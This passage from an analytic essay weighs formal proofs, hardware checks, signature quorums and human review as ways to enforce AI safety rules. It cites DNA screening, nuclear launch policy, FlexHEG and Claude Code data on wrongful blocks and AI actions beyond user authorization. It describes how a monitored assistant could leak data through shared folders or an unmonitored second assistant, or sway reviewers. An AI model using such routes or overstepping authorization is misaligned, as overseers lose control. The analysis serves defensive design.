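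A rule against leaking information in any form fails the first condition. Suppose the assistant reads a patient's test result and then books a meeting for 9 o'clock. If it would have chosen 10 o'clock after a different result, anyone who knows the pattern can learn the result from the calendar. Whether the booking leaks information therefore depends on what the assistant would have done after a different result, which the monitor cannot observe. The monitor could prevent the leak by forbidding all bookings after the assistant reads a file, but that would also block a lot of ordinary work.

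A rule that something must eventually happen fails for a different reason. Schneider gives the example of a customer who has paid for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else until the customer receives it, but the seller can still do nothing. There is no particular moment when the seller breaks the rule, because the seller might still deliver later.

The two halves of the always/never rule for nuclear weapons differ in much the same way. A lock can help ensure that a weapon never arms without a code, because that only requires blocking an action, but it can't make the weapon work when the president orders its use. Likewise, a device that vetoes an AI system's bad actions can't make the system do anything useful. Later researchers showed that monitors able to insert and suppress actions can enforce some additional rules, but people then have to trust the monitor to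 act well on its own.

A proof checked before a program runs can establish more than monitoring the program can, because a proof can cover every possible run. In principle, it could show that the assistant's choice of meeting time never depends on the test result. But the proof would have to cover the assistant's whole decision procedure, which is extremely difficult for a neural network. Checking individual actions was meant to avoid that problem.

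Even when a rule is enforceable, the designers have to list every relevant action. Schneider warns that a system might have many ways to send a message, some hidden deep inside it. An AI assistant blocked from sending e-mail might put the summary in a shared folder. It might also pass the file to a second assistant whose monitor has *r* set to 0. The designers could prevent this by sending the value of *r* along with the data, as the guarantee processors do with their logs of operations. This would work only if every device the data reaches follows the same system.

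### Screening DNA orders

Many companies that make DNA to order already combine an authority check on the customer with a compliance check on the order. Biologists design a sequence on a computer, send it to a supplier and receive the physical DNA by mail. Most of them want it for ordinary research or medicine, but suppliers check because a few sequences could help someone make a dangerous pathogen or toxin.

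The customer check covers whether the buyer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate reason to want the DNA. It is broader than checking a launch code, since a supplier may look at the buyer's institution and past work, but it still mainly concerns the person. The sequence check compares the order with sequences experts consider dangerous, whoever is buying.

The sequence check and the customer check each make up for a weakness in the other. A vaccine laboratory may have good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, so a sequence check alone would block useful work. A trusted laboratory may also employ someone who wants to misuse its account, which a customer check alone might not detect. When software flags an order, a person usually examines it and, if necessary, asks the customer what it is for.

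The sequence check is practical because the supplier has the entire order and can compare it with known dangerous sequences without a world model. But resemblance to a dangerous sequence is a proxy for the ability to cause harm. Some harmless sequences resemble dangerous ones, and researchers have found that screening software can miss sequences it ought to flag. Neither check can establish what the customer will do with the DNA.

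A provable contract could guarantee that a DNA synthesizer never makes anything on a list of dangerous sequences, or anything without a supplier's approval, but it would not guarantee that the list was complete. Replacing the list with the rule "make no DNA that could hurt anyone" would require a model of how any sequence would behave in a living body.

### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

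Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that this sort of gap is a general problem for using formal verification in AI safety. A proof gives certainty about a system of symbols with fully stated rules. Physics, chemistry and biology don't provide a complete set of such rules for predicting events in the world. Even if they did, the prover would need accurate data about starting conditions, and nobody could collect enough about a human body, let alone a city. Dickson concluded that verification could give guarantees about rough approximations of an AI system's behavior over short periods, but not strong guarantees about what it would do in the physical world.

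Omohundro's main reply to such criticism is that he only wants to protect the infrastructure that a hostile AI system might attack, so that software has no security holes and hardware does not leak secrets. He doesn't expect to prove that something as complicated as a brain will always behave safely. Engineers would describe the software and hardware formally and design them so that a specified class of attackers could not break specified rules. People can already do this, but it takes so much work that they usually try only when the stakes are high. Omohundro expected AI to make it fast and cheap.

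He was right that AI would transform the writing of proofs, and his reply partly answers Dickson's objection, because engineers can choose designs that are easy to model, which biologists can't do with the human body. Whether a chip can reveal a key is a much better subject for a proof than the effects of a new protein. But the proof also assumes "a specified class of attackers". If it covers attackers who can send any message to the chip, it doesn't cover one who heats the chip or measures its power use. When proofs take less work, engineers can cover more kinds of attack, but only kinds that someone has already thought of and described.

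Another critic told Omohundro that a hostile AI system could work outside the protected infrastructure, for example by building its own in a hidden place. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem. He suggested networks of sensors that would provably transmit nothing unless they detected a specified situation, so that countries could watch for hidden AI systems without spying on one another. But he said he did not yet understand the dynamics very well. He envisions a safe world in which every AI system runs on a single proven infrastructure, and he thinks the period before then is the riskiest.

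Dickson has the stronger case about the physical world. Omohundro's approach seems most useful for guaranteeing rules about the machines themselves, such as who can copy a model or how many operations a chip performs, and those guarantees are valuable. But the rules against harmful DNA and unlawful strikes are not about the machines themselves, and Omohundro does not show in his replies how to prove compliance with them.

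### Keeping a human in the decision

US policy rejects full automation for nuclear weapons. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" in every case for informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* sets out this commitment and earlier versions. In 2022 the Biden administration had promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing such decisions. Congress's statement of policy in the defense act for 2025 is narrower, requiring "positive human actions" only in executing the president's decisions.

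Under the Pentagon's general definition, adopted in 2012, a human is "in the loop" if a weapon needs a human operator to select and authorize specific targets. A human "on the loop" can stop an automated attack but does not have to approve it first. According to the Arms Control Association, most nuclear-armed states loosely agree that humans should keep control, but they have no agreed definitions or limits on the use of AI in nuclear operations. Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed the principle of human control in 2024, but it is unclear whether either country has acted on it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction*.

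Congress has considered a firmer rule. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee did not adopt a separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting. Liang described the bill's passage as uncertain.

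Even people who favor military AI tend not to support automating nuclear launch decisions. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Robert Peters (2026) of the conservative Heritage Foundation wants the Pentagon to use AI to understand how a conflict might escalate. But he thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

The Soviet Union was more willing to automate. In the 1980s it developed a system called Perimeter to retaliate if an American attack killed its leaders. If the system lost contact with those leaders and nuclear weapons were exploding, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles. A machine could check these conditions largely through sensors and communication links. The conditions did not include whether the retaliation would be lawful, and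 the officers would have had little means of finding out.

The American policy requires a person to take part, but it doesn't require that person to judge whether an order is lawful. Two launch officers who authenticate an order and turn their keys would satisfy it. The policy also seems to allow a device that could only block a strike, since people would still have to order and carry out any launch. It would rule out hardware that launched weapons by itself whenever a list of conditions was met.

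AI may affect the decision long before anyone proposes to automate it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* predicts that AI will enter the nuclear system first through early-warning sensors and decision-support tools. One hazard it lists is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. In 1979 Defense Secretary Harold Brown's "human safeguards" worked because officers could compare the warning display with other sensors. If one AI system combined all the sensor data into a single assessment, an officer would still be in the loop, but would have only a few minutes to question the assessment and might have nothing separate to compare it with.

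## Who may change the rules, and what a refusal costs

Somebody has to be able to correct a wrong airport boundary in the delivery drone's world model. Anyone who can correct it can also deliberately make it wrong, or replace the whole safety specification with one that permits everything. So even a device that doesn't check who proposes an action needs to check who authorized a new rule before loading it.

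*Governable AI* (2025), another design for hardware that enforces safety rules, sets out this step. An official signs the new rules with a hardware key, and the enforcing device checks the signature before it loads them, much as a chip does with signed firmware. The design can also require several officials to sign, much as a law needs a majority in parliament. If *S*′ is the new specification, the device's rule is:

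> Load *S*′ if at least *k* of the *n* authorized parties have signed it. Otherwise keep *S*.

A pass is not evidence that the new rules are good. If the signers deleted the rule against breaking into a computer without its owner's consent, an AI system could supply a valid proof that the attack on the hospital complies with the specification.

### Signatures, deadlines and a fallback

FlexHEG is a proposed secure processor that would sit between an AI chip and the outside world. Its designers want rules that people can update but no single party can control. Petrie and Aarne give the update check as a short program that accepts an update once it has counted valid signatures from *k* different authorized parties. Adjusting a number within a set range could require fewer signatures than replacing the whole system.

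An update can also change who may approve later updates. The parties need this power because one of them may lose its key or leave the agreement, but it lets a hostile group that gathers enough signatures once take control of later updates. If any three of five parties can approve an update, three of them can remove the other two from the list of approvers. Requiring more signatures to change that list than to change ordinary rules would make this harder.

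New rules have no effect on chips whose owners don't install them. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor could block a chip unless its owner installs an update regularly, for example every three months. The owner could then ignore a new rule for up to three months. As with chip licenses, a shorter interval would reduce the delay but burden honest owners more. A companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), suggests starting with an interval of perhaps a month, while engineers are still finding bugs, and lengthening it later.

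If the parties cannot agree on the next update before the current one expires, every chip stops. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the existing rules. But if all five parties agreed to tighten the rules, three of them could secretly sign an extension of the old ones for their own data centers, and the chips there could not detect that newer rules exist. The parties could require chips to report which version they are running, although an owner might claim that some chips had been lost in transit. They could also keep each party's signing key inside a secure processor that will not sign two conflicting documents.

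The designers also consider a permanent fallback, a minimal set of rules that nobody could revoke and that would apply once a chip's other rules expired. These might allow any computation on a group of chips too small to train a dangerous model, and a few larger jobs that authorities had already approved as safe. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights because it limits what the parties can take away from a chip's owner. But nobody could force owners to fix a security flaw in the fallback, and the authorities could not withdraw their permanent approval of an AI model after somebody discovered a dangerous use for it.

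### Five parties and one lost key

Suppose five governments hold the signing keys and an update needs *k* signatures. Then any *k* governments can pass a harmful update, and any 6 − *k* can block a necessary one. Suppose each government independently has a 10% chance of signing a given harmful update and a 10% chance of failing to sign a given necessary one. If all five must sign, the chance that a harmful update passes is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, and the chance that a necessary one is blocked is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

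| Signatures required (*k*) | Governments that can block an update | Chance a harmful update passes | Chance a necessary update fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 4 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.001% | 41% |

Three signatures look best here only because of the invented numbers. Governments that disagree about AI would probably refuse more than one update in ten. If each refused 30% of the time, 16% of necessary updates would fail with a threshold of three and 83% with a threshold of five. The governments also may not decide independently. If three of them follow the same ally, that ally controls the rules under a threshold of three.

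Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement requires unanimity among a small group of major states or blocs. They expect major states to insist on a veto, because without one the others could agree on a rule that slows down the type of chip a rival mainly uses. Under unanimity, the government least worried about a risk decides how strict the rules are. Unanimity also helps a state that cheats, because a state that found a way around the hardware could refuse to sign the repair and might then be the only one the rules did not bind. Aarne and Petrie admit that this could make the arrangement unacceptable to key states.

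Honest people can cause a deadlock too. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a professional society for experts in codes, held an online election in which three trustees each had part of the key to the results. All three parts were necessary, and one trustee lost his, so the society had to void the election (Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* quotes its explanation). According to heise online's *WTF*, the society had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking itself out. Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025) reports that it then decided to require only two of the three keys. The society could vote again, but if governments locked themselves out of the update process for AI chips, hospitals and companies that relied on those chips might lose service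 before anyone could fix the problem.

### Where the chain of rules ends

A quorum check examines only the signatures on a new rule. Tegmark and Omohundro would also constrain its content, through what they call a provable meta-contract. This is a formal limit on how people may create or change other contracts. It might define a voting procedure or require every contract to obey local law, and at the highest level it might encode "basic human values". If *M* is the meta-contract, the rule for updates becomes:

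> Load *S*′ if at least *k* parties have signed it and there is a valid proof that *S*′ satisfies *M*. Otherwise keep *S*.

Suppose *M* requires every specification to keep drones out of airports. Even all five governments together could not repeal that rule, but they could still move the airport boundary on the map unless *M* also protected the world model.

A higher contract can specify who may change *M*, but then somebody has to decide who may change the higher contract, and so on. The chain has to end either with people who can change the top rule, which requires an authority check, or with a rule that nobody can change, which makes any mistake permanent. Under an unchangeable rule, a drone carrying a defibrillator to a passenger collapsed on the runway would have to stop at the boundary, even if everyone involved wanted to let it through.

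Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that the social design of contracts needs enormous work, but they don't say who would write the highest one. That contract is also the most important, yet its rule, "basic human values", is the vaguest, and a proof checker could not interpret it.

More modest limits are easier to write. Aarne and Petrie describe a "ratchet", under which rules can only become more permissive. Making updates voluntary would have much the same effect, since owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. Either approach would protect owners from abusive new restrictions, but it would also prevent anyone from restricting a danger discovered later. Aarne and Petrie think a broader limit, such as a ban on rules that favor particular states, would be difficult to express precisely enough for a machine.

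Rules built into the chips cannot bind a state that makes its own chips without the guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie accept this but argue that the gradual switch to unrestricted chips would at least give other states time to react.

### Surveillance and coercion

Hardware that restricts what the most powerful chips can do could also help a government control people, weaken its opponents and stay in power. AI chips have many more ordinary uses than enriched uranium, so strict control of them would affect far more of everyday life.

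Petrie and colleagues concede that a global system would have "significant potential for abuse", and that whoever sets the rules could easily exert great power over how people use the devices. If a chip needs a current license to do any work, the license issuer can shut it down remotely. Tegmark and Omohundro propose a similar mechanism as a safety feature. Their GPUs would need a steady supply of expiring digital tokens, and the issuer could shut down every AI system that depended on the tokens by ceasing to issue them. The same mechanism could serve safety or coercion, depending on who issues the tokens and why.

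In their 2024 report, the flexHEG designers, Petrie and colleagues, reply that the processors belong in data centers, not on personal devices. The design would be open to inspection, and the processor would send nothing out without the owner's permission. Several states would have to sign any new rule. A government determined to control AI could use cruder methods, such as selling chips only to licensed cloud companies and requiring those companies to monitor their customers. The designers argue that automatic local checks would protect privacy better than such methods.

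These replies are only partly reassuring. People now use AI in data centers to write, search for information and organize, so the processors can affect politics even if they are kept off personal devices. The owner's permission protects the cloud company more than its customers. Several governments might all welcome a rule that made it harder to criticize them.

The comparison with cruder methods also leaves out the people needed to carry out those methods. A government that controls AI through cloud companies needs many employees to cooperate, and some of them may leak its orders, delay them or refuse to follow them, as officers in the nuclear chain of command might. Hardware that enforced a rule automatically would need fewer people to cooperate, so it would make bad rules easier to enforce as well as good ones.

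The designers' best answer is to use the hardware only to verify claims, such as the size of a training run, and not to block anything. This gives governments much less power to coerce, although a government could still punish anyone who declined to verify a claim. The hardware also can no longer stop a forbidden action before it happens.

### When refusal is cheap

Nuclear planners accept few barriers after a valid order because deterrence depends on the enemy believing that the weapons will work. This is the "always" half of the always/never rule. A legal check that often blocked lawful orders by mistake could tempt an enemy to attack in the hope that it would block retaliation.

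Most AI actions are different, because somebody can try again or wait. Refusal is dangerous mainly when doing nothing causes harm.

| Action by an AI system | If the device wrongly refuses | If the device wrongly allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a trained model | The release is late | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Order a strand of DNA | A laboratory waits for a manual check | Someone may build a pathogen |
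| Delete a company's old files | The files take up space | The company may lose data it needs |
| Disconnect a hacked computer | The intruder keeps stealing data | Staff lose a working computer for an hour |
| Raise an alarm about a hospital patient | The patient may die | A nurse checks on a healthy patient |

For publishing, DNA orders and deletions, the device should refuse when it has no proof. For the alarm, it should probably allow the action without proof. The case of the hacked computer is less clear, because an attacker who could fake the signs of a break-in might trick the AI system into disconnecting everything. The delivery drone can brake, but some machines have no safe way to do nothing, such as a passenger aircraft, which cannot stop in midair.

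### A million actions a day

Suppose a company's AI systems propose a million actions a day, and ten of them violate the specification. The other 999,990 comply, but for 1% of these the AI cannot find a proof in time. The device has to refuse them:

> 999,990 × 1% ≈ 10,000 wrongful refusals a day

If the specification and world model are right, the device also refuses all ten violations, so only about one refusal in a thousand is justified. At two minutes each, reviewing all the refusals would take about 334 hours a day, or 42 people working eight-hour shifts.

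Anthropic's Claude Code lets an AI model write and run programs on a user's computer. Another AI model checks proposed actions, so the check is a judgment and not a proof. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports tests on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff and 52 real actions in which the AI had gone beyond what the user authorized. A quick filter wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the unauthorized ones. When a slower review reconsidered the actions the filter had flagged, wrongful blocks fell to 0.4%, but the share of unauthorized actions missed rose to 17%.

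The table applies those rates to the company with a million actions a day.

| Check | Wrongful refusals a day | Violations allowed, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter | About 85,000 | 0.7 |
| Quick filter and slower review | About 4,000 | 1.7 |
| Proof required, with 1% not found in time | About 10,000 | None, if the specification and world model are right |

The rates for missed violations are rough because they come from only 52 cases. Even so, the slower review removed about 81,000 wrongful refusals a day but allowed one more violation. That trade might be sensible for accidental file deletions but not for the release of a pathogen.

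Anthropic can tolerate wrongful blocks because most of them require a single retry. The AI receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the tool stops and prompts the user.

### The pressure for overrides

People who face 1,000 wrongful refusals for every justified one will want a way around the device. Users of Claude Code reacted similarly when the tool asked them to approve actions one by one. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they approved 97% of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

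Anthropic also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was making the automated check the default. The testers also weren't risking their own code, so they may have been less careful than people would be at work. But the decline during a session is consistent with fatigue. If staff reviewing the company's 10,000 daily refusals did as well as the testers overall, they would stop one or two of the ten violations and approve the rest.

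The simplest override is a signature from a manager. If *o* is the override, the device's rule becomes:

> Accept (*a*, *p*, *o*) if *p* is a valid proof that *a* satisfies *S*, given *W*, **or** *o* is a valid override signature for *a*. Otherwise reject.

The attack on the hospital has no valid proof, but the device allows it if the manager signs. For anyone with the override key, the device again works like a PAL, checking only who gives the command. The override also defeats the quorum, because one manager could permit anything *S* forbids, even though five governments may have spent months agreeing on it. Requiring the same five governments to sign every override would close this gap, but they could not handle thousands of refusals a day.

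A narrower override would let an operator approve an action only when the AI had run out of time to find a proof, not when the device could show that the action broke a rule. For example, an operator might approve a drone's route through heavy air traffic, but could not tell a drone to continue toward the airport when it had too little room to stop. The override would still let through violations that the device could not recognize.

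Claude Code has a partial version of this, which Anthropic calls "hard denies". For example, the automated check should never approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. The user can still switch to another mode or run the command themselves, so hard denies restrict the AI but don't stop a determined user.

### Combining the checks

Requiring both a proof and a signature is the strictest arrangement. It suits actions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as publishing a powerful model, but it would be a poor choice for routine work because each requirement adds its own wrongful refusals. If 1% of the company's compliant actions lacked a proof and, independently, 1% lacked a signature, the device would wrongly refuse nearly 20,000 actions a day.

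For routine work, designers can approve narrow types of action in advance. Claude Code lets the AI read and search files without a check. It also lets the AI edit files inside the user's project, because the user can review those changes afterward. In automatic mode, it keeps narrow permissions that users have granted, such as running a program that tidies code, but suspends broad ones, such as running any Python program. If advance approval covered 90% of the company's actions, only 100,000 a day would need a new proof, and wrongful refusals would fall to about 1,000. Refusals would probably fall by less than that, because the actions easiest to approve in advance are also the easiest to prove safe on the spot.

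Advance approvals can also go out of date, as the approval to strike the army headquarters did when refugees camped there. They are safest for actions whose effects do not depend on changing facts. Approvals for other actions should expire, or apply only while a sensor confirms the conditions that justified them.

People seem to review more carefully when they have fewer and larger decisions to make. Claude Code's users rejected 3% of requests to approve single actions but 39% of the plans it presented, though some of that difference may be because the plans were worse. Still, it would make sense to send people only the refusals for which the AI cannot find a permitted alternative. If it found one for 95% of refusals, about 500 a day would remain, and ten or eleven people could review them all, spending ten minutes on each.

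Reviewers also need protection from persuasion by the AI. Anthropic removes the AI's explanations from the input to its automated check, so the AI cannot argue for a bad action. A human reviewer could likewise start with the proposed action and the missing step in the proof, without the AI's argument for going ahead.

In many cases, the reviewer could supply a missing fact instead of signing an override. Suppose the AI is trying to test a computer at the bank but cannot prove who owns it. The reviewer could call the bank and sign a statement that the bank owns the computer and agrees to the test. The AI could use that statement as a premise, and the device would still check the rest of the proof. A dishonest reviewer could sign a false statement about the hospital's computer, but the statement would be specific enough for an investigator to check later.
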